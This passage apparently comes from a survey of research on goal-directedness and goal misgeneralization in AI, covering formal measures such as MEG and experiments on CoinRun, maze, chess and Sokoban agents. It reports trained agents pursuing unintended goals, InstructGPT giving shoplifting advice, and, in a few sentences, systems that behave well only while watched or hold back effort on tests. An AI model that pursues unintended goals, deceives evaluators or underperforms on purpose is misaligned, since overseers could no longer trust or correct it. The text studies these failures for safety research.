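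But the result depends heavily on what is on the list. On one path, the triangle seemed to head for one balloon and then switch to another. The device explanation was far more probable for this path when agents had to keep the same goal throughout, but the agent explanation was far more probable when the researchers allowed agents to switch goals occasionally. The observer also has to supply the four candidate goals, so Ngo's objection still applies.

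Longer lists create another problem. If the device side can use any computer program, one of those programs could take a goal and work out the best action for reaching it. Every agent could then also be described as a device with a fixed number of extra bits, so the evidence could favor agents only up to a fixed limit. Orseau and colleagues considered also penalizing the device side for computing time, but the agent side's planning would carry no such penalty, so everything might then look like an agent. To compensate, they suggested penalizing goals more heavily, for example by doubling the number of bits each one counts for, though no observation could show that doubling is correct.

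Shimi didn't think the paper succeeded in formalizing the intentional stance, but he called it a great first step because it gave people something concrete to object to. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024), Xu and Rivera pointed out that Orseau and colleagues had tested their approach only in small grids.

### How much simpler the goal is than the behavior

Kosoy proposed a definition that needs no list of candidate goals. She wanted to know whether you could tell from a system's policy alone that it has goals. To exclude utility functions like the one in Shah's construction, she required that the goal be much simpler than any policy that achieves it equally well.

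Let $C$ measure how much a program costs, counting its length, its running time, the memory it uses, and the time and memory needed to prepare it, which for a neural network means training. A policy $\pi$ has goal-directed intelligence of at least $g$ if there are a utility function $U$ and a set of initial beliefs $\zeta$ such that every policy $\pi'$ that does at least as well as $\pi$, judged by $U$ and $\zeta$, satisfies

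$$C(\pi') \ge D_{KL}(\zeta_0 \,\|\, \zeta) + C(U) + g$$

The term $D_{KL}(\zeta_0 \,\|\, \zeta)$ measures how complicated the beliefs are by comparing them with a standard starting point $\zeta_0$ that favors simple environments. Suppose a delivery robot's goal has a complexity of 200 units, its beliefs have a complexity of 300, and no program with a complexity below 5,000 delivers parcels as well as the robot does. Then the robot has a goal-directed intelligence of at least 4,500.

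Shah's construction gets a score near zero, because a utility function that records everything the policy does is about as complex as the policy. In the discussion of Kosoy's proposal, someone objected that any policy can be turned into a reward function by adding only a tiny wrapper. Kosoy agreed and said this was why her definition ignores such reward functions. A policy must instead have some other goal that is much simpler than the policy itself. The twitching robot can't have one, since its own program is already very simple.

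Counting only a program's length seemed to cause a problem, because a program that plays a game perfectly may be hardly longer than a statement of the game's goal. It can simply add the short instruction "try every possible plan and choose the best one." Kosoy therefore included the logarithm of the running time, so that a brute-force search through all strings of $n$ bits adds about as much to the measure as storing $n$ bits. She later concluded that length alone also gives a consistent definition, but that no computer could run a perfectly goal-directed policy under it.

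If the goal and the beliefs are fixed, $g$ is essentially Yudkowsky's measure of optimization applied to policies, with more weight given to policies that need fewer resources. Kosoy conjectured that a random process is very unlikely to produce a policy with a high $g$. She also hoped to prove that a policy with a high enough $g$ has a well-defined goal, but she thought her first formal statement of this was false and would need changing.

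This definition answers the complaint that every behavior has a goal. In principle it also answers Ngo's objection, because it covers every possible utility function. But nobody can use it on a real network, because they would have to show that no simpler program does as well. Kosoy listed the difficulty of calculating $g$ among the open problems.

### Five criteria for a definition

In January 2021 Shimi and his co-authors published a review of what people had written about goal-directedness. They compared the task to science, with intuitions about clear cases playing the role of data. As *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* relates, they found five properties that a definition should account for:

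- Restricted goals: not every utility function counts as a goal.
- Explainability: describing the system in terms of goals makes it easier to predict.
- Generalization: the system adapts to changes in its environment and keeps pursuing its goal.
- Far-sightedness: it considers the long-term consequences of its actions.
- Efficiency: a more goal-directed system achieves its goal faster or with less waste.

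Some of these criteria are more widely accepted than others. Generalization has support from psychologists, who have spent more than 50 years studying the difference between habits, which are automatic and inflexible, and goal-directed behavior, which takes more effort but adapts when circumstances change. The criterion of far-sightedness comes almost entirely from people who worry about AI risk. Mark Xu's *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* leaves it out of its list for internal mechanisms. Xu thought that far-sighted agents were more dangerous but no more goal-directed, since the only internal difference might be a single number that determines how much the agent discounts the future.

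Efficiency is also a debatable criterion. The review distinguished it from the ability to achieve the goal at all, which a system needs only to a minimal degree. A weak chess player wants to win as much as a strong one does. But researchers had designed agents called quantilizers, which pick at random from, say, the best 10% of actions instead of always taking the best. A quantilizer might run a successful paperclip factory without turning everything else into paperclips. It isn't obvious that this deliberate inefficiency would make it less goal-directed.

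The review then compared existing proposals with the criteria. The intentional stance met them fairly well but was too vague, because Dennett hadn't specified what makes one explanation better than another. Ngo's six traits also did well, but they gave less help in predicting what a system would do. The reviewers found Kosoy's definition and Fernandez's test especially promising. Fernandez's test looks for the simplest way to predict a system.

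One commenter thought they had gone about it the wrong way, and that researchers should look for a definition that makes the standard arguments about AI risk work. If there wasn't one, the commenter argued, that would be good news because the arguments would be wrong. Shimi replied that proving that no such definition exists would be extremely hard. He preferred to formalize what people already meant and then see whether the arguments held up. Shah sided more with the commenter. He thought the section on explainability described well what people mean by goals, but he doubted that such a definition could say much about AI risk.

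Ngo objected for a different reason. The advanced systems people worried about did not exist yet, so he wanted a definition that would help predict whether a training process will produce a goal-directed system. He also pointed out that a deceptive system might behave well while anyone was watching, so its past behavior might not reveal its goal. Shimi answered that you can't study how goal-directedness emerges in training until you can check whether a given system has it. The criteria make it easier to see what a proposed definition leaves out, but they don't measure how goal-directed a particular system is.

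### How much better than chance a goal predicts

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) provided such a score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It measures how much better you can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random.

To make the comparison, you have to know what the goal predicts. A perfect agent would always take the best action, but real agents make mistakes. So for each level of success, MacDermott and colleagues take the policy that reaches that level while otherwise acting as randomly as possible. This gives a range of model policies, from random to perfect, that assume nothing about the agent except its goal and how well it does. The score uses whichever of them best predicts the real system:

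$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi^{\text{maxent}}} \; \mathbb{E}_\pi \left[ \sum_{D} \left( \log \pi^{\text{maxent}}(D \mid \text{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|\text{dom}(D)|} \right) \right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the system's actual policy, $U$ is the goal, and the sum covers all the system's decisions $D$. $\text{Pa}_D$ is the information available to the system when it makes a decision, and $|\text{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options it has. The first logarithm is high when the model policy gave a high probability to what the system did. The second is what the first would be if all options were equally likely.

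Their example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. Suppose it goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. The model policy that predicts it best also goes toward the cheese with a probability of 0.8. Using logarithms to base 2, so that the answer is in bits, the score is

$$0.8 \log_2 \frac{0.8}{0.5} + 0.2 \log_2 \frac{0.2}{0.5} \approx 0.54 - 0.26 = 0.28$$

MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, which give 0.19 for the same result. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 1 bit, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. Over 100 independent choices, the 80% mouse provides about 28 bits of evidence, which favors cheese-seeking over random movement by more than 200 million to 1.

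A mouse that goes away from the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.28 bits, because the cheese's location predicts its movements equally well. MacDermott and colleagues noted that you could give such a mouse a negative score instead. Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, and a system always scores 0 for a goal it can't affect.

If you don't know the goal, you can choose some variables the system might care about and look for the utility function over them that gives the highest score. This partly answers Ngo, because you only need to know what kind of thing the goal is about. It also deals with Shah's construction, as long as the variables don't include the system's actions. If they do, any policy that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score.

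MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a grid where an agent has to reach a goal square while wind pushes it toward a cliff. They trained a small neural network to find the goal that best fit the agent's behavior. The score was 26.1 when the agent moved at random 10% of the time, 2.9 at 50%, and 0.09 at 90%, so an agent that mostly moves at random doesn't seem to be pursuing a goal.

In a second experiment, the researchers made the task easier by extending the goal from one square to four. An optimal agent's score for the goal they had set fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because reaching a larger target is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it. But when they used the network to find the goal, the score barely changed, from 34.3 to 35.4. The agent always headed for the nearest of the four squares, so its behavior fit a narrower goal better than the one they had set.

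Another result concerns goals that serve other goals. If an agent can affect next week only through what happens tomorrow, it must appear at least as goal-directed toward tomorrow's state as toward next week's. You can therefore find evidence of a long-term goal before it plays out. But you can't tell from the score which of the two states the agent ultimately wants, which is often what matters for safety.

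Like the intentional stance, MEG can't identify the lander's goal from its training, because "land on a pad" and "land on something red" score exactly the same there. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledged that the measure applies only to the situations in which you observe a system. They thought understanding the system's internal algorithm might eventually work better, but that behavioral measures were more practical for the time being.

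The formal proposals give very different results for the thermostat. The method of Orseau and colleagues gives it about an even chance of being an agent. Kosoy's definition gives it a goal-directed intelligence close to zero because its program is so simple. MEG gives it the maximum score if its choice to heat or not always brings the room closer to the set temperature. MEG measures only how much better the goal predicts the thermostat's behavior than random guessing does, not whether a simple mechanical rule would predict it just as well.

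### Whether the system would adapt

One way to tell real goals from apparent ones is to change the consequences of a system's actions. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering agents*, defined agents roughly as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A post with the same title gives the example of a rock in a pipe that happens to be exactly the right size to reduce the flow of water. The rock is not an agent under this definition, because it would not grow if the pipe were wider.

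This definition explains better than a score based on past behavior why a rock isn't an agent, however well its effects fit some goal. The lander is harder to classify. If you swapped its thrusters after training, its rules would make it steer the wrong way, so it isn't an agent by this definition. But if you swapped them before training, it would learn different rules, so the answer depends on whether you count the training process as part of the system. The same question came up about evolution and the digger wasp.

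MacDermott and colleagues, who said that the work of Kenton and colleagues had inspired theirs, found another problem with it. The method requires someone to label certain variables as mechanisms, meaning the rules by which other variables behave. But you can describe the same mouse and cheese with or without such variables, and the method finds an agent in only one of the two descriptions. MEG gives both the same score.

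A more recent paper, *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, also proposes tests that intervene on a system, to find out whether it has a mechanism that stores information about a goal or only appears to have one.

### The case against an objective measure

Rajcic and Søgaard had several reasons for denying that such measures can be objective. Some of their objections to MEG are technical. If there is no cheese in the grid, for example, every way of moving is equally good for getting cheese, so MEG can't distinguish a mouse that is looking for cheese from one that is wandering around. The same happens if the mouse will fall into a black hole whichever way it goes.

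MEG gives a score of 0 in both cases, which seems reasonable if you read 0 as a lack of evidence. Rajcic and Søgaard replied that 0 is also the highest possible score there, so every behavior is equally goal-directed. They also noted that the black hole result depends on how you set up the model. If you include which route the mouse took, the score might be positive.

Their objection about detail is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just not to be hungry. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. For any goal, you can add another condition that the behavior so far also satisfies. The same problem had appeared in the grid with the cliff, where the measure ranked a narrower goal above the one the researchers had set. You can sometimes tell such goals apart with an experiment, for example by replacing the cheese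 with other food, but there will always be further conditions to test.

They also objected to the assumption that there is only one agent. If two mice compete for the cheese, each has to consider what the other will do, and what the other expects it to do. The diagrams behind MEG can't contain such loops. Methods from game theory can handle them, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. AI systems increasingly deal with people and with each other, so this limits the measure's usefulness beyond toy problems.

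Examining a system's internals may not show whether it is goal-directed. Xu and Rivera had trained classifiers to recognize goal-directedness from a network's internal activity, using networks trained with sparse rewards as goal-directed examples and networks trained with dense rewards for comparison. Rajcic and Søgaard answered that two systems can pursue the same goal through completely different mechanisms. A goal may also depend on things outside the system. A mouse that has learned to look for something yellow can be searching for cheese without representing cheese, just as the lander was searching for landing pads during its training without representing them.

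To support this, they trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks that involved separating two clusters of points. They then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned, and it did no better than chance. This is fairly weak evidence about goals, because separating clusters of points is hardly the kind of goal that worries people, and the classifier was given only raw weights, whereas Xu and Rivera had used activity. A study of mice that Rajcic and Søgaard cite is more relevant. It found that the animals' brains tracked their progress through a task at each step, and the researchers didn't need to assume that the mice represented the final goal.

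Rajcic and Søgaard concluded that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a particular formal model fits a system. Khetarpal, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) similarly argued that agency, which they defined as the capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, can be measured only relative to a frame of reference. The three different results for the thermostat fit this view well.

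But a measurement can depend on a frame of reference and still be useful. Speed does, and people who use the same frame will agree on a car's speed. Orseau and colleagues had presented their probability as subjective from the beginning, and MacDermott and colleagues described theirs as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides. So the critique mostly rules out the claim that a system has one true degree of goal-directedness, which neither group had made. Rajcic and Søgaard accepted that the measures might be useful as long as people state their assumptions.

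They recommended putting AI systems in realistic simulations and watching for features such as persistence, without trying to identify goals. They admitted that people's use of AI keeps changing, so a simulation may soon be out of date. Ngo's point about deception is a problem for this approach as well, since a system that recognizes a simulation could behave differently in it.

### Testing language models

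Language models are difficult to score with MEG because their actions are text. MacDermott and colleagues warned that measuring a model's goal-directedness toward its own output would reveal very little, for the same reason that Shah's construction reveals very little. Researchers have to choose something the text affects, such as whether a program runs or a user changes their mind, and they need to be able to try different policies in the same environment. This may take too much computing power for a large model.

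In 2025 Tom Everitt, who had also worked on MEG, and several colleagues, including Shah, published a test for language models. Rajcic and Søgaard describe it as a way to separate a model's ability from its willingness to use it. Everitt and his colleagues first estimate a model's abilities in controlled settings. Then they work out how well a model with those abilities would do on a larger task if it used them as well as possible, and compare this with the model's actual performance.

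Suppose a task requires three measurements, and a model gets each kind right 90% of the time when that is all it has to do. If it tried equally hard on the whole task, it should get all three right about 73% of the time, since $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$. If it manages only 50%, lack of skill at measuring doesn't explain the difference. It may be making less effort, for instance by measuring something once when it should have checked the result.

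This test answers the objection that earlier measures confused having a goal with being able to reach it. A stone in the mouse's place would no longer count as uninterested in cheese, because a stone that does nothing is doing all it can. The test also makes clear what it means for one model to be more goal-directed than another on a certain task. However, it depends on the estimates of ability, so a model that held back equally in the controlled settings and in the full task would seem to be doing its best.

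Researchers assign the goal in this test. A high score shows that a model uses its abilities to do what someone asked, which is also what its developers want. The worry about inner alignment concerns a goal that nobody assigned, such as the lander's pursuit of red ground. To find such a goal, researchers have to change the situation so that the intended goal and the suspected one would lead to different actions.

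## What experiments on trained networks show

In 2021 researchers began running tests of this kind on trained networks. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained agents in simple video games where two goals earned the same reward, then changed the games so that the two goals required different behavior. The agents stayed competent but often pursued the goal their designers had not intended. The researchers did not look for internal search. Others have since found some planning inside trained networks, but those networks were playing their games well.

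### The coin and the wall

Koch and colleagues used Procgen, a collection of games that generate new levels automatically so that an agent can't succeed by memorizing them. In CoinRun, one of these games, the agent starts at the left end of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin at the right end. Only the coin gives reward. After training the agent on 100,000 levels, the researchers put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the far right, and it generally ignored the coin unless the coin was in its path.

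Counting coins is a poor way to measure whether an agent is pursuing them, because an agent that always runs right will hit many of them. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment on 50,000 test levels. Their agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a program that only moved and jumped to the right at random. The trained agent's small advantage may come entirely from avoiding monsters and pits. In one level it jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it. Armstrong and colleagues were promoting their company's own remedy, but a test in *Goal Misgeneralization* by Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) provides similar evidence. When they made the coin invisible, the agent earned almost exactly as much reward as before.

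More varied training reduced or eliminated the problem. When Koch and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent ran past it about a third as often. Shah and colleagues trained an agent with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level, and it then found coins anywhere in the level. However, this remedy requires knowing in advance which feature of the training levels to vary.

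Even in this simple game, it was hard to identify the wrong goal. The agent consisted of an actor, which chose its moves, and a critic, whose estimates of future reward helped to train the actor. The critic's estimates were highest near the end wall, with no discernible difference when a coin was visible, so the critic seemed to assign high value to reaching the wall. To test whether the actor was also aiming for the wall, the researchers made it permeable. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it kept moving right and passed through, although the critic gave the highest value to the position just before the wall.

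The designers had rewarded reaching the coin, the critic assigned high value to the wall, and the actor moved right. The critic would have been the obvious place to look for a stored objective, but it would have given a wrong prediction of the agent's behavior. This supports Shah's doubts about finding an objective in the weights and checking it. The test is limited because agents of this type don't use the critic to choose moves. Mikulik had suggested comparing them with DQN agents, which choose moves using their value estimates.

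### Keys, gems and a misleading partner

Koch and colleagues built Barnett's maze of keys and chests, where only opening chests earns reward, and found that a trained agent could behave like the key collector he had imagined. They trained it in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys pictured in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying. The researchers gave no percentage for either behavior. The network was feedforward, as Barnett had imagined, and had no memory of earlier frames.

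A version of the maze in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) shows why training doesn't stop an agent from valuing keys for their own sake. In levels with 3 keys and 10 chests, such an agent will collect all three keys and eventually open three chests, which is roughly what an agent that values only chests would do. Training on these levels therefore gives almost no extra reward for valuing chests instead of keys. The difference matters in levels with 10 keys and 3 chests, where seven of the keys are worthless and collecting them delays opening the chests.

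In another maze, the agent learned to find a yellow gem and then had to choose between a yellow star and a red gem. Apart from occasionally getting stuck in a corner, it almost always went for the star. Training didn't favor color over shape, so the result depended on which feature the network learned more easily.

At worst, these agents failed to earn reward. An example from Shah and colleagues comes closer to Barnett's definition of malign generalization, which requires a result worse than complete failure. An agent in a simulated 3D world had to visit colored spheres in a certain order. It gained reward for each correct sphere and lost some for each wrong one. During training, the agent often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow that partner. When the researchers replaced the partner with one that always chose a wrong order, the agent still followed and kept losing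 reward. An agent that did nothing or moved randomly would usually have scored 0 or 1.

The agent could observe its own past rewards, so it had the information it needed to notice the mistake. It could also still find its way around obstacles. When the researchers instead turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. This was a failure of its capabilities, and it lowered the score much less. Other researchers had built the agent to study how agents learn from one another, not to fail.

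### From objective robustness to goal misgeneralization

Koch and colleagues called their finding a failure of "objective robustness", a term Hubinger had used in 2020. They took the intentional stance, defining an agent's goal as whatever aim is useful for predicting its behavior, and didn't assume that the agent represents this aim explicitly. They noted that this definition excludes the trivial objective that assigns a value of 1 to whatever the agent does.

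In a separate discussion of terminology that year, the group compared the two interpretations of inner alignment then in use. Hubinger's focuses on the network's own objective, and Shah's focuses on generalization. In Shah's approach, the first question is whether training rewards the right behavior in the situations that come up, and the second is whether the network behaves acceptably in all other situations. Goals still help with the second question because they let you predict behavior, but the problem remains even if a network has no well-defined goal. The group avoided the term "inner misalignment" for their results because many readers would think they had demonstrated mesa-optimization.

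Shah proposed "goal misgeneralization" as a replacement, and the experimenters adopted the term in 2022 when they revised their paper as *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The revised paper states that goal misgeneralization can happen without mesa-optimization, which the experiments neither demonstrate nor address. It also applies Orseau's method for telling agents from devices to paths that the researchers constructed by hand. The method gave a probability above 99.9% that a path leading directly to the wrong place came from an agent, and 7% for a path that mostly wandered. These results test the method but don't show how it would classify the trained networks.

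Shah and colleagues extended the concept beyond reinforcement learning. By their definition, a model's goal misgeneralizes in a new situation if three things are true:

- The model is capable of doing the intended task there.
- Its behavior doesn't fit the intended goal.
- Its behavior does fit some other goal.

"Capable" means that a little further training or a better prompt would get the model to do the task. They called this provisional because nobody had a good definition of a network's capabilities. The definition explicitly doesn't require the model to represent a goal or search. It is essentially the middle level Shah had described to Mikulik in 2019, plus a condition that separates a wrong goal from a lack of ability.

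This broader definition covers language models. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, ten example conversations in which the model evaluates an expression such as x + y − 3 after asking the user for the unknown values. Every example had exactly two unknowns. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. But when there were none, as in 6 + 2, it tended to ask what 6 was before answering, as if it had to ask at least one question. It is debatable whether to call this a goal or just a pattern copied from the examples, but the definition applies either way.

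Another of their cases shows how hard it can be to classify a real model. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store, although OpenAI had trained it to be harmless. It may have learned to be informative from harmless questions and then applied this to a harmful one. But OpenAI had told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness first during training, so they may have preferred such answers. If so, the model was doing what training had rewarded and had not misgeneralized. To tell which explanation is right, you need to know the ratings as well as the model's answer.

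Shah and colleagues acknowledged that they had designed many of their examples to produce the failure, so the examples show that it can happen but not how often it does. The distinction between failures of goals and of capabilities still matters in practice. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that plans with a model of the world and scores the results with a learned reward model. A better model of the world would normally reduce the system's mistakes, but if the reward model is wrong in a consistent way, the same improvement helps the system plan more competently toward the wrong goal.

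### Predicting what an agent will go for

The early experiments showed that agents can learn the wrong goal, but did little to help predict which one. In a much larger study, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to use an agent's training history to predict which goal it would learn.

Researchers trained 108 agents to reach an object of a certain color and shape, such as a red cross, in a small maze. Some agents trained with only one target object, while others trained with one and then with another. Brown and Young later trained 190 more agents, in mazes that could also contain a second, worthless object. The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. The tests used all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, including some with a color and shapes that no agent had been trained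 to pursue. Each agent attempted each pair 100 times.

Training had never asked the agents to choose between two such objects, so their choices might have been erratic. To find out, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that

$$P(\text{the agent chooses } A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the two scores. If a cross scores 2, a ring 1 and a diamond 0, the agent should choose the cross over the ring and the ring over the diamond 73% of the time each, and the cross over the diamond 88% of the time. No set of scores would fit an agent that usually preferred crosses to rings, rings to diamonds and diamonds to crosses. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs. For 89.73% of the remaining pairs, they correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often.

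Shah's objection that the coherence theorems rule out no behavior doesn't apply to this kind of consistency, because the outcomes here are just the objects, and an agent could easily have failed the test. But passing is weak evidence of anything like deliberation. An agent that headed for whatever looked most like its training goal would also have consistent preferences, because if A resembles the goal more than B does, and B more than C, then A resembles it more than C.

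The agents' preferences also depended on their whole training history. Agents often kept valuing features of their first goal after a second stage of training unrelated to those features. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more, and it learned to value the new feature less than it otherwise would have.

Brown and Young explained this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features, and training on an object raises their values until the object is worth some fixed amount $c$. In a simplified version where the agent learns all features equally easily, each of the goal's two features gains

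$$\frac{c - v}{2}$$

where $v$ is what the object was worth before. Suppose $c = 4$ and every feature starts at zero. Training on a red cross raises "red" to 2 and "cross" to 2. If you then train the agent on a red diamond, that object is already worth 2 because it is red, so "red" and "diamond" gain only 1 each. The red diamond is now worth 4, as required. But "cross" is still worth 2, so a red cross is worth 5. The agent will reliably go to red diamonds when they are the only object around, and will prefer a red cross if it sees one.

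The full model also estimates how easily the agents learn each feature and how much training on one feature changes the value of others. It uses 57 parameters to model all 298 agents, each of which has 4.8 million parameters. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the preferences of agents with two stages. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order seems to have a fairly small effect overall.

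In these experiments shape mattered more than color, whereas Koch and colleagues' agent had followed color, choosing the yellow star over the red gem, although both groups used similar networks in mazes. This difference suggests that we can't yet predict such preferences without data from closely related agents. Brown and Young tested only one type of network and one training algorithm, and trained each agent only once.

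Researchers who study maze agents hope to understand large AI models, which developers also train in several stages, some meant to shape the model's values. If the same pattern holds there, a later stage could produce the right behavior in every situation it covers but leave an older preference in place elsewhere. The maze experiments show how this could happen, but not how consistent a large model's preferences are.

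### A goal that researchers could move

These results concern behavior. To show that a network is a mesa-optimizer in the 2019 sense, researchers would also need to find that it considers several options, scores them by an objective it represents, and acts on the scores. The two main tools for this are probes, which are small classifiers trained to read information from the network's internal activity, and interventions, which change that activity to check whether the behavior changes too. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but it takes a successful intervention to show that the network uses it. If neither finds search, the network may still be searching in a way that researchers did not test for.

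Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, including Turner, studied one of the networks from the earlier misgeneralization experiments in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). In training, the network was rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese that was always somewhere in the top right corner of a maze. Koch and colleagues had reported that such an agent ignores the cheese when it is elsewhere and goes to the corner. But in about 5,000 mazes where the agent had to choose between the cheese and the corner, Mini and colleagues found that it reached the cheese about 71% of the time.

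Three distances predicted the agent's choice of path with 82% accuracy. One was the straight-line distance to the cheese from the square where the paths split, which mattered even after the researchers accounted for path length. Cheese just behind a wall therefore attracted the agent more than cheese the same number of steps away but farther in a straight line. An agent that only compared route lengths wouldn't behave this way. Mini and colleagues concluded that the network has several goals and that the situation determines which one it pursues.

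The researchers then examined a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. Eleven of these channels seemed to track the cheese's position. The researchers replaced the numbers in those channels with numbers from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the decision point changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

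Changing a single number out of 32,768 was often enough to send the agent to a place the researchers chose. But this worked less well for places far from the path to the top right corner, and moving the cheese worked better than any change to the channels. The network must therefore have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers hadn't found.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to finding a goal that researchers can locate and edit, like Carlsmith's "goal slot". It still doesn't meet the full definition. Mini and colleagues weren't testing for search, and it's unclear whether the channels represent an objective. If you convinced a hungry person that there was cheese in the next room, they would go there, but you would have changed their beliefs and not what they want. The edited numbers may work in the same way, by representing where the cheese is, and whatever makes the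 agent approach cheese could be elsewhere in the network.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Shah had expected AlphaZero to remain very good without its hand-coded tree search, while a co-author of the 2019 paper suspected that the network itself was already doing some search. Evidence from a similar program supports both views. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network inside Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine based on a neural network. This network has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess when it chooses each move in a single pass, without the engine's search.

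"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" tests whether the chess network Leela Chess Zero looks ahead to future moves or only recognizes good moves from the current position. It uses 22,500 chess puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker network doesn't. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to a square where a pawn has to capture it, and then a rook gives checkmate. To find the knight move by calculation, a player has to foresee the rook move after the capture.

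The network processes each of the 64 squares separately and passes information between them, so the researchers could interfere with one square at a time. They altered each puzzle position slightly, in a way that affected the best move, and copied the resulting activity for one square into the network while it was working on the original position. Doing this for the square where the piece lands on the third move sharply reduced the network's confidence in the correct first move, on average by the equivalent of a drop from 50% to 13%. The unrelated square with the largest effect in each puzzle produced an average drop equivalent to going from 50% to about 37%.

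Jenner and colleagues also found a component that often carries information from the square of the third move back to the square of the first. Blocking this single connection, one of about 1.5 million of the same kind, was enough to reduce a confidence of 50% to 18% or less in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A simple probe could read the square of the third move from the network's activity with 92% accuracy. The same probe reached only 15% on a network with random parameters, so the high accuracy did not come from the probe alone.

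This is strong evidence that the network looks ahead in difficult positions. But the researchers followed only one line of play in each puzzle, and said they had not tested whether the network compares several, which is what they would call search. They had also selected positions where look-ahead was likely to matter, and didn't claim that the network uses it everywhere. Leela's developers had trained this network to match the results of an earlier model's tree search. Hubinger and colleagues had predicted that training could produce search without anyone intending it, but look-ahead is less surprising in a network that learned by imitating a search program.

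*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025), a follow-up study of the same network, found signs of look-ahead to the fifth and even the seventh move, though the probe was much less accurate at that distance. Cruz also tested puzzles with two promising lines of play. When he disrupted the squares involved in one line, the network often switched to the other. This suggests that the network considers more than one option, which brings it closer to the 2019 definition. The effects varied a lot with the type of position, so the network may have a collection of specialized methods rather than one general search procedure.

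Neither study identified an objective that the network uses to score its options. Leela has an obvious candidate, since the same network estimates the probability of winning, drawing and losing. But the studies did not show that Leela uses this estimate to compare lines of play, and, as with the CoinRun agent, a network's value estimates can disagree with its choices.

Look-ahead may not decide the move even when it works. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats Jenner and colleagues' tests on "forgotten" puzzles, where the network loses a correct solution before it settles on a move. The paper concludes that look-ahead still works in these puzzles, but learned preferences about moves override it. If other networks work like this, finding a search process and checking its objective wouldn't be enough to predict their behavior. Barnett had made a similar point with his switch-case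 agent, whose route-finder works perfectly but is called at the wrong moment.

### Planning in Sokoban

The best evidence for learned search comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level impossible to solve. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent whose designers gave it no planning algorithm or model of the game.

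The researchers first trained probes to find concepts useful for planning. They then watched how plans formed in the agent's internal activity, and finally changed those plans, which changed the agent's behavior accordingly. The agent began to form plans at about the same point in training as it began to benefit from extra time to compute before moving. You would expect this of a system that searches, since a system that follows fixed rules has no use for the extra time.

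The agent's method strongly resembles bidirectional search. To find a route for a box through a warehouse, for example, this algorithm traces paths forward from the box and backward from the target at the same time until the two meet. The agent seems to do this for several parts of the level in parallel.

Training can produce planning even when a network has no built-in search procedure and no search program to imitate. This confirms a central prediction of "Risks from Learned Optimization" and counts against the idea that networks rely on heuristics whenever they can. The Sokoban agent clearly meets the search part of the 2019 definition, but it is less clear that it has an explicitly represented objective. A backward search has to start from a target, and in Sokoban the targets are visible on the board. The agent may always plan from those targets without having a separate function that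 scores outcomes. You could test this by training the agent to push boxes onto something else and seeing whether it keeps its planner and changes only the starting point.

Experiments on wrong goals and experiments on planning have so far used different networks. Koch and colleagues' agents pursued the wrong goals, but nobody has shown that they search. The chess and Sokoban networks plan, but they do so to win the game or solve the level, as their designers intended. A Sokoban agent trained only on levels where every target is red could both plan and pursue a wrong goal. If it later planned routes to red squares that weren't targets, researchers could observe a misaligned search as it happened.

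### Language models

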